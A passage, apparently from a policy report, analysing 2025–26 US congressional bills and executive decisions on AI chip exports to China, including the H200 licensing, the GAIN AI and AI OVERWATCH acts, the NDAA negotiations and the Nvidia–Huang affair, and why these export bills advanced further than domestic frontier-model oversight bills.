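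His objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against a ping check. If a landmark server fails, the regulator loses some information, but every chip keeps working. Even an accidental fault in a licensing server, however, could stop a law-abiding customer's data centre if its chips need a licence to run. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) supported both location checks and time-limited licences, so its full plan would have this weakness even though a ping check alone would not.

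Checking a chip's location and disabling the chip are easy to confuse, partly because supporters often discuss them together. IAPS lists "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip that couldn't verify its location, as something regulators might add later. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry that a future firmware update would add such a lock. In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better, according to the Taipei Times (2025). He didn't mention shutting chips down, but his remarks came within days of China's accusation and were unlikely to calm such fears. The Decoder reported that software experts had told Reuters a chip's location could be verified without weakening its security.

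The Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip because the Chip Security Act would not give the government a key to anyone's data. That is correct, and a ping check reveals only that a chip is active and roughly where it is. The Action Fund also says that companies would keep the location data unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but this is less certain because the July 2025 draft would let the Commerce Department demand the data anyway. The limits on what the government collects would therefore depend largely on the department's own rules.

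## Limits on chip sales to China, and the defence bills that carried them

In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that China's cyber regulator later alleged had a backdoor. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. BIS could make each of these changes without a vote. Members of Congress who objected needed a statute, and two years in a row they tried to get one by adding chip measures to the defence bill.

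### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the limits that BIS set in 2023. The main limit is on total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The general limit is 4,800. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 296 × 8, or 2,368. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion and scores 15,832, more than three times the limit and nearly seven times the H20's score.

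The score understates how well the H20 runs large language models, though the chip is poor for training them. A trained model has to read its weights from memory to generate each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, which BIS had banned from China.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and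 the 2018 export-control law forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received a 25% cut. A BIS rule implementing the policy took effect on January 15, 2026. According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), the agency moved the H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An exporter must check who the customer is, have an outside laboratory test the chips, and ship no more than half as many to China as to customers in the United States. The chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff and avoid the ban on export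 taxes. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

Under this cap, if Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. A cluster of 500,000 H200s running at full speed could complete a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in less than three days, so the cap would allow China a great deal of compute. But the cap should tighten as the chip ages, because American customers are moving to newer products, and China's allowance falls by one H200 for every two fewer that they buy.

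So far, few H200s have gone to China. BIS granted licences in May 2026, but H200 sales there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of the year, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Faisal reported that by December Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200, though it still earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from less advanced chips in China. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, mentions documents showing that the administration had approved huge sales to Chinese companies. Those approvals can be consistent with low sales, since a licence permits a sale but doesn't oblige anyone to buy.

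The weak sales undercut Lutnick's argument, because China can't become dependent on chips it doesn't buy. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% at the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%. Nvidia and AMD blame American restrictions for this kind of shift. The restrictions surely contributed, but the Chinese government was also steering buyers to domestic suppliers, and kept doing so after Washington relaxed its rules.

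Critics in Congress objected to negotiating over export controls as much as to the number of chips. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wanted Congress to set the policy by law so that it would not depend on talks with Beijing and technology executives. The White House replied that its export controls were the strictest in modern history and that the Biden administration had also let critical technology go abroad. Nvidia sold some chips to China under Biden, including the H20, but no H200s.

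### The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, in 2025, and Warren was among its supporters. The act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. To sell them to China or another country of concern, a company would have needed a licence. To get one, it would have had to certify that American buyers had already had the chance to buy the chips, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it was not offering the foreign buyer a better price or terms.

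Suppose Nvidia had 100,000 chips to sell, American cloud companies wanted 80,000, and a Chinese company wanted 50,000. Under the act, Nvidia could have applied to sell the Chinese company only the remaining 20,000. If American companies wanted all 100,000, as they often did for the newest chips, the Chinese company would have got none. The act would therefore have worked almost like a ban during a shortage, but it would have blocked few sales when chips were plentiful, or for an older chip that few American companies wanted.

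The act did not require a judgement about what China might do with a chip, so people who disagreed about that could more easily support it. It also stood to benefit American companies that buy chips in bulk, and Microsoft supported it. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the act would solve a problem that didn't exist. If Nvidia was right, the certificates would have been little burden, and it is hard to explain its strong opposition by that argument alone. A better reason to worry was that a large American buyer could have placed orders partly to keep chips from a competitor abroad.

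The Senate included the act in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which passed 77 to 20 in October 2025. The House version had no such provision, so the negotiators reconciling the two bills had to decide whether to keep it. Faisal reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove it. The negotiators left the act out of the compromise they published on December 7. Trump announced the H200 decision the next day.

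BIS later adopted a mild form of the idea. Its January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. BIS can drop this condition, like the rest of the rule, whenever it chooses.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act: a temporary ban and a chance to object

The H200 decision led to a more direct bill. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and Banks championed it in the Senate. Mast's committee approved it on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present.

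The act would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips, those at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line, to China and other countries of concern. For other advanced chips, including the H200, the administration would have to tell Congress about a licence and wait 30 days, during which Congress could block it.

Congress reviews large foreign arms sales in much the same way and has never stopped one by passing a resolution against it, which suggests that the power to block licences would be weak. The Supreme Court decided in 1983 that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can sign or veto. A president who had just approved a sale would presumably veto a resolution against it, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump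 vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

The 30-day wait would still have some value. BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, so members of Congress often learn about a sale from the press or not at all. With advance notice they could hold hearings or embarrass the seller before the chips left the country.

The temporary ban would be much stronger because it would need no further vote, but it would be short. The Senate package of July 2026 had already cut it from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news article that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted. If the ban had begun at the end of 2026, it would have expired in mid-2028, more than four years after Nvidia announced the first Blackwell chips. By then those chips would probably be several generations old. Supporters can answer that 18 months matter a great deal when AI is advancing so quickly,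 but sales could resume under the weaker review once the ban expired.

Faisal wrote that by December the act also had a clause, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies that use chips remotely in foreign data centres.

### Chipmaking equipment and rewards for informants

Two other bills dealt with where China gets its chips. The MATCH Act is meant to slow China's own chip production. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it with Schumer, Jim Risch and Andy Kim. It would direct the Commerce and State departments to persuade allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to adversaries. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to bring their controls into line. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies.

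The bill mostly concerns ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. It can't sell its most advanced machines to China, but Chinese factories have made fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet machines by printing the same layer several times. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing could gradually disable equipment that China already owns. An earlier version of the bill would have forbidden ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead.

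The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. American industry groups warned that the threat of unilateral controls would damage diplomatic relations. That damage would matter because export controls work better when allies help enforce them. But without a deadline, each ally has a reason to wait while its companies keep selling.

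The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, by Senators Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) and Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota), would pay people to report chip smuggling. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

BIS would set up a secure website for reports. If a report was credible, the agency would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive between 10% and 30% of the money BIS collected, and would be protected from retaliation by an employer. Warner and Rounds modelled the scheme on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards for reports of financial fraud.

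The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million sale could bring a fine of $200 million and a reward of $20 million to $60 million. Warner's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that had carried out transactions of more than $100 million each.

The scheme would work best against American companies, which have assets that the government can seize. A foreign shell company may never pay its fine, and the informant would then get nothing. The programme would also start with no money, because Congress would fund it entirely from fines. Even so, informants could catch frauds that location checks and inspections miss, such as the dummy servers and false identities alleged in the Super Micro case.

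| Measure | What it would do | How far it had got by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Passed the Senate in the fiscal 2026 NDAA; negotiators removed it |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban the most advanced chips for 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block other sales | House committee; leaders agreed to add it to the fiscal 2027 NDAA |
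| Chip Security Act | Require checks on whether exported chips have been diverted | House committee; leaders agreed to add it to the fiscal 2027 NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | House committee; leaders agreed to add it to the fiscal 2027 NDAA |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report smuggling | Passed the Senate on its own |

### July 2026: three bills in one package

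Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts turned to the defence bill again in 2026. On July 14, reporters learned that all three would be in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that the leaders managing a bill assemble for the chamber to adopt together. Measures in the package rarely get separate votes, so opponents usually have to persuade the leaders to remove them. Roll Call reported that Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include Tom Cotton's version of the Chip Security Act.

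Banks and Warren, who agree on little else, had led the campaign for the three bills in the Senate. The article that Banks's office reposted called the decision "a big win for China hawks". The administration had not taken a public position on any of the bills. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy told Chow that Beijing firmly rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the defence bill.

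On the same day, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because they opposed the war in Iran and the bill's cost. Their party was thus blocking the bill that would carry one of the chip bills, which Schumer, a fellow Democrat, was sponsoring.

A week later, on July 22, the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that most Democrats voted against it over the war. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification rules on voters. Trump had threatened to sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, and Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass it. Controversial measures can usually pass as part of the annual defence bill, but in 2026 the chip measures depended on agreement about a war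 and an election law.

### Lobbying before the election

The delay gave opponents time to seek changes to the package. On September 3, several industry groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led the effort. The groups warned that even the "impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology would make foreign buyers stop trusting it. Roll Call noted that Anthropic was an exception among the large AI companies.

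This objection applies whether or not a location check is secure, because foreign customers may buy elsewhere if they believe, even wrongly, that Washington can control their chips. China's accusation against the H20 showed how easily a government can spread that belief. But Nvidia has since weakened the argument by requiring newer cloud companies abroad to use its own location software, which it presumably would not have done if it expected to lose many customers.

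In late September, Mills relayed a Politico report that Nvidia and AMD had also stepped up contact with the White House and senior Commerce Department officials. The companies wanted the administration to ask lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions. The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

At the time, Chinese President Xi Jinping was making a state visit to Washington, and Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner. Warren wrote to Trump on September 22 to demand an assurance that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. Senate Democrats held a news conference the next day to press Republicans for votes on the chip bills. On September 29 Huang was expected back at the White House to discuss AI with Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, whose support the bill's negotiators would need.

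Mills thought it plausible that cutting China off would speed up its own chip industry, but added that the two companies stood to gain financially from the argument. The evidence is mixed. China has put great effort into its own chips whenever the United States tightened controls, but it also turned down many H200s that it could have had. If the Chinese government wants domestic chips regardless of American policy, selling China more American chips would help its AI developers in the short run without doing much to slow Huawei.

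### The Huang affair

In early November, news reports revealed that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that may have diverted Nvidia chips to China. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Jensen Huang confirmed the relationship, but in his written statement to the Senate he denied ever giving her sensitive or confidential information.

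The relationship and the suspicions about her made Nvidia's assurances about its customers harder to accept, though they don't prove that anyone diverted a chip. Lawmakers immediately used them to push for the chip bills. In a joint statement on November 9, Warren and Banks said the news made their concerns "even more urgent" and called on Congress to put the bills in the NDAA. Foster asked colleagues to get the Chip Security Act "across the finish line". The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), a Reuters report, named Nvidia as the biggest opponent of both that act and AI OVERWATCH, citing a former congressional aide who had dealt with the company for months.

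Huang resigned on November 12 and returned as chief executive eleven days later, according to headlines from the public radio programme Marketplace. Nash reported that he returned after Trump vouched for him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported from Huang's testimony that Trump had called him twice while he was away, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

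Huang's friendship with Trump had been Nvidia's main advantage over Congress, but it now made the company harder for the White House to defend. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group ARI told Reuters that, after the revelations, siding with Nvidia against Congress would hurt the administration. His group favoured the bills, so he had a reason to say this, but he also acknowledged that White House support was still the main hurdle.

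The government was already acting against some suspected smuggling. By the end of November, federal investigators were examining whether companies had illegally rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, according to Nash. Members of both parties concluded that the department needed firmer instructions from Congress.

### Huang before Congress

On December 1, Huang answered questions privately for more than eleven hours before members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House China committee. Two days later he appeared at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*.

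Tim Scott, the committee's chair, had withheld his support for the chip measures since July. He endorsed them that morning, shortly before he opened the hearing, and Political Wire quoted Politico's description of the move as "a significant endorsement". In his opening statement, he said that national security had been "jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

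Warren told the committee she wanted to know how Huang had put profits ahead of national security for years, and why the government had let him. She said his private life was not the main issue. The committee pursued her question by authorising a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

Republicans criticised Huang just as harshly. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested his mistakes reflected arrogance, not naivety. Ricketts questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas for Nvidia's board members. Banks reminded him of the GAIN AI Act and said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. "And now you're saying you're for it?" he asked. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

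Huang's written statement mostly described changes at Nvidia. The company had appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Huang also wrote that American customers should get the most advanced chips first and should be able to get more of them than customers in any other country. This is close to the purpose of the GAIN AI Act, though he did not endorse any bill. He wrote that the government sets the policy and Nvidia's job is to comply with it.

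The affair probably helped the bills by making it harder for Nvidia to get them removed, as the company had done with the GAIN AI Act, and by giving Scott a public occasion to stop holding out. But Senate leaders had already chosen all three for the package in July, four months before the news broke, and the House committee had approved them by then too.

Supporters also expected Trump to find the result hard to veto. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the president wanted the defence money and continued funding for the war in Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress gained more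 control over chips.

### The compromise text of December 8

House Republicans published the compromise fiscal 2027 NDAA on December 8, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives lists nine divisions in the bill, on subjects ranging from weapons purchases to forests, and none is named after the SAVE America Act.

A 2026 report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай*, describes two chip provisions. One limits shipments of certain chips to mainland China and Macau to 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The other requires the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern, which include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea.

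The 50% cap closely resembles the one in BIS's January rule for the H200, so it would change little at first. Its main effect would be to stop future administrations from raising or abolishing the cap without Congress's approval. The cap is also a concession to Trump, because members who had attacked the H200 decision as a gift to China would be writing a law that assumed such sales could continue, as long as the United States got at least twice as many of the chips.

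The compulsory refusals go further. BIS already bans Blackwell sales to China, but it could relax that ban as it relaxed the one on the H200. The text would require the department to refuse the sales. RIA does not mention the 18-month limit in the earlier version of AI OVERWATCH, and the provision would matter much less if the refusals expired.

Under the wording that RIA reports, the duty to refuse a licence might also fail to cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, because the subsidiary is neither located nor registered in China. BIS's own rules depend on where the parent company is based, so the subsidiary would still need a licence, but the department would be free to grant it.

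RIA mentions neither the Chip Security Act nor the MATCH Act. Congressional leaders had agreed to include both, as Faisal reported four days earlier, but negotiators could have changed or dropped them in the final text, as they did with the GAIN AI Act the year before. The provisions in the compromise still needed approval from both chambers and Trump's signature. If Congress did not finish the bill by January 3, 2027, members would have to reintroduce the chip measures in a new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

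## Why the export-control bills advanced further than domestic oversight

By early December 2026, six of seven bills on chip exports and remote access had won a vote in a committee or a full chamber. None of the three domestic oversight bills, listed first in the table, appears to have had one.

| Bill | Aim | Who is regulated | Committee | Furthest stage | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Test the largest models and forbid dangerous releases | Developers, large data centres, chip sellers, cloud companies | Senate Commerce | Referred to committee | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent |
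| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Government tests of the largest models | Developers | Senate Commerce | Referred to committee | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Evaluation and reporting for frontier models | Developers | House | Introduced | 1 Republican and 1 Democrat, with four others from both parties |
| Remote Access Security Act, 2025–26 | Let BIS control remote use of chips | Cloud companies and their foreign users | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | Passed the House, 369–22 | Republican lead in the House; 2 Republicans and 2 Democrats in the Senate |
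| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Give American buyers first claim on chips | Chip sellers | Part of the Senate defence bill | Passed the Senate; negotiators removed it | Republican lead, Democratic support |
| Chip Security Act, 2025 | Detect diversion of exported chips | Chip exporters | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | House committee, 42–0; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill | 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats in the House |
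| AI OVERWATCH Act, 2025 | Ban sales of the best chips to China; review others | Chip sellers | House Foreign Affairs | House committee, 42–2; a similar ban is in the December 8 defence text | Republican leads, Democratic support |
| MATCH Act, 2026 | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | Equipment makers, mostly foreign | House Foreign Affairs | House committee; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill | 2 Republicans and 2 Democrats in the Senate |
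| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward reports of smuggling | Nobody new; raises the risk for smugglers | House Foreign Affairs | Passed the Senate; House committee | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat in the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act, 2026 | Let cloud companies report suspected misuse | Nobody; reports are voluntary | House | Introduced | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat |

Both groups of bills had sponsors from both parties, so bipartisan sponsorship doesn't explain why the export-control bills advanced further. Romney's bill had only fifteen days before the Congress ended, but lack of time doesn't explain why the AI Risk Evaluation Act didn't advance. It was still pending a year after its introduction, whereas the Chip Security Act got its committee vote after ten months.

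Nearly every export bill concerned China, relied on BIS and put its direct costs on companies that sell chips or computing power. Any of these features could explain why the export bills advanced further, and ten bills are too few to separate their effects. Exceptions such as the GAIN AI Act, which had the same advantages as the other export bills and still failed, are more informative.

### A ready-made law, agency and committee

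Members who write an export bill can add to an existing system. BIS already lists controlled chips, decides licence applications and collects fines. The Chip Security Act could add a condition to existing chip categories, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act could pay informants from fines BIS already collects. For their domestic oversight bill, Romney and his colleagues had to design a new office and procedures for evaluation, review and appeal.

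Congress also had simpler options for domestic oversight than creating an agency. BIS sent AI developers a compulsory survey within 88 days of Biden's order, and Congress could have made that survey permanent. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have placed its testing programme in the Energy Department, which already had laboratories and staff cleared for secret work, but the bill still stalled.

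Committees probably mattered more, mainly because of who ran them. Brian Mast, who introduced AI OVERWATCH, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved his bill and four others in the table, including the MATCH and Stop Stealing Our Chips acts. Rocco welcomed the progress of those two acts in *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*. Bill Huizenga, the Chip Security Act's chief House sponsor, chairs a subcommittee, and Tom Cotton, who leads the bill in the Senate, chairs the Intelligence Committee. The Senate sent both of its domestic oversight bills to the Commerce Committee, which none of their sponsors chaired.

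A committee with clear jurisdiction can also hold a bill back. Tim Scott, the chair of Senate Banking, did not endorse the chip measures until almost five months after other leaders had agreed to add them to the defence bill.

Sponsors of a federal safety bill have to decide whether it should override state laws regulating AI developers. Export bills avoid this dispute because states can't run their own export policy. The question divided people who otherwise wanted regulation. *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes ARI's campaign against the override in the draft Great American AI Act. ARI and groups such as Public Citizen and Encode had gathered thousands of petitions from voters in Massachusetts alone. The same draft also contained federal oversight of frontier models and supplied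 the FRONTIER Act's section on that subject.

### Rivalry with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told reporters on November 12, 2026, that he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for doing so, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, one of the most left-wing Democrats in the Senate, backed all three measures proposed for the defence bill. She wanted no chips or chipmaking equipment to go to China and said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", as Faisal reported.

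Supporters backed the bills for different reasons. Cotton called keeping chips from China a matter of national security, not business. Warren attacked the power of technology billionaires. Senate Democrats also used the bills to accuse Trump of weakness towards Beijing, and Roll Call described their September news conference as an attempt to pressure him during Xi Jinping's visit. Republicans could vote for the same bills to look tough on China.

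Some of the sponsors were also used to working together. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to support the Chip Security Act along with three other bills. Huizenga and Bill Foster were also among the leaders of one of these, on nuclear energy cooperation with Europe. The other two dealt with hybrid warfare and Chinese influence on European universities. FDD Action presented chip tracking as one more foreign policy measure.

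By late November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported signs that the coalition might have a veto-proof majority. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, expected Warren and several Republican colleagues to "put the screws to these people" even if pressure from Trump reduced his party's interest.

Almost everyone in the debate wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about whether selling it chips would help. Opponents of the bills also claimed to be defending America's lead. In a letter sent during the previous year's defence bill negotiations, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) argued that tracking American chips would give China "a unique opportunity" to win customers in the world semiconductor market. Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick also argued for keeping foreign buyers dependent on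 American technology.

The same rivalry weakened the case for domestic oversight. A senator who worries about China has an obvious reason to stop Nvidia from selling chips there, and an equally obvious reason to hesitate before delaying an American model. This opposite effect on the two groups of bills is probably the most important difference between them. It doesn't explain why the GAIN AI Act failed, though, since that bill targeted China as directly as any of the others.

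Romney's group used rivalry with China to argue for a safety bill, but too late in the Congress for the outcome to show much about whether that argument could work. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would be a better test because it covers weapons use by foreign adversaries and had much more time. It didn't advance either, but its sponsors relied less on China in arguing for it.

### The defence bill as a vehicle

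A Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans wanted to put new chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, which was more likely to become law than a separate bill.

The defence bill could also have carried AI safety rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (October 2026) discussed provisions on organised shoplifting, the Export-Import Bank and data centres in orbit. The shoplifting measure had passed the House by 348 votes to 60. If negotiators could find room for that measure, they could have found room for tests of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons, a subject closer to defence.

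The legislative vehicle therefore explains how export bills could become law better than why leaders chose them. Leaders mostly picked bills that had passed a committee almost unanimously. None of the domestic bills had such a record, so if leaders had added one, negotiators would have had to settle disputes about tests, thresholds and state laws themselves. That this influenced leaders is an inference from their choices, because none of them has publicly explained why they left out domestic oversight.

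Two of the export bills advanced without being attached to the defence bill. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, and the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Neither has become law, which suggests that attachment to the defence bill matters most at the final stage.

The defence bill also helps opponents, because they can focus on the few people who write the final text, and a provision can be removed without a recorded vote. In September 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to the four party leaders of the House and Senate to express "serious concerns" about the GAIN AI Act. By December 3, negotiators had dropped it from the defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described this as a massive victory for Nvidia.

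In 2026 some opponents tried again. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column for the conservative site Townhall, called for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry. This time the negotiators published a text with at least two limits on chip sales to China.

### Who pays, and who lobbies

Most of the direct costs of export bills fall on companies that sell chips and on foreign buyers. Some American AI developers could gain, because they compete with Chinese developers and buy from the same chipmakers. A domestic testing law would put the costs on the American developers.

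The GAIN AI Act came closest to offering American buyers a benefit. In a letter to Congress, Carson and Cass (2025) called the chips "the jet engines of the modern economy" and argued that American firms, universities and start-ups shouldn't have to wait behind foreign competitors. Brad Carson is the president of ARI, and Oren Cass runs American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, so the argument appealed to people with quite different politics.

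How much American buyers would have gained depends on whether they were short of chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* noted that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked up for about twelve months, and quoted Huang telling investors that "everything's sold out". Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* quoted Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said the company had been shorter of space and power than of chips over the past few years. Both accounts may be right, since a buyer can face a long wait for the newest chips and still lack the space and power to run them. But if Hood's experience was typical, first claim on chips was worth less than the bill's supporters suggested.

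Microsoft supported the act anyway. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and the GAIN AI Act in the third quarter of 2025, the first quarter in which it spent $1 million on lobbying, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). In June 2026, NBC News reported that six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology had endorsed the Chip Security Act. They presumably hoped that some exporters would become customers.

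American industry, including large AI developers, was divided over the export-control bills. Anthropic supported export controls, but OpenAI and Google belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, which led the campaign against the Chip Security Act. Anthropic's support also doesn't explain why the export-control bills advanced further, because the company wants domestic oversight too.

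Lobbying records give only a rough idea of how strong the opposition was. Companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter, but they give one total for all subjects and a list of the bills they discussed, so a filing doesn't show how much they spent on any one bill. Quiver Quantitative, which tracks these disclosures, listed $1.44 million for Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025 in one notice and $1.46 million in another. The filing named the Chip Security Act and the defence bill, along with export-control rules, energy and quantum computing.

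At that rate, Nvidia would spend about $5.8 million a year on lobbying across all subjects. Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million against the GAIN AI Act, but that figure looks more like its total lobbying for a year than its spending on one bill, unless Nvidia spent a great deal that these filings don't cover.

Nvidia did not spend especially heavily on lobbying. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, Amazon about $4.36 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. These companies all lobbied on export controls, but also on taxes and trade. Nvidia's influence probably came more from Huang's access to Trump than from its lobbying budget.

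The distribution of costs better explains why the GAIN AI Act failed than why the other export bills advanced. Political scientists often find that a few companies with a lot to lose can defeat a policy that helps many people a little. By that reasoning, the export bills should have had a harder time than most.

The White House's position changed between the two defence bills. In 2025 it openly sided with Nvidia. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the act would revive key features of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump had just abandoned, and that similarity is unlikely to have helped the act's chances. In July 2026, when leaders chose three chip bills for the next defence package, the administration had taken no public position on them. The domestic bills also faced an administration with little interest in compulsory tests, but they lacked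 the committee votes that would have made them politically difficult to oppose.

### Smuggling, DeepSeek and other events

In the week after the Huang affair became public, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Congress had become more likely to restrict China's access to chips further. The advocates wanted that result, so their prediction is weak evidence. But Chinese AI companies, which had money at stake and no such motive, evidently took the threat seriously too. Reuters reported that they were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad because they feared new limits on remote access.

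The affair also weakened the officials who had resisted tighter controls. Some lawmakers were already criticising Lutnick because the administration had refused to put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist. Two people told Reuters that senior White House officials were now discussing whether to remove him.

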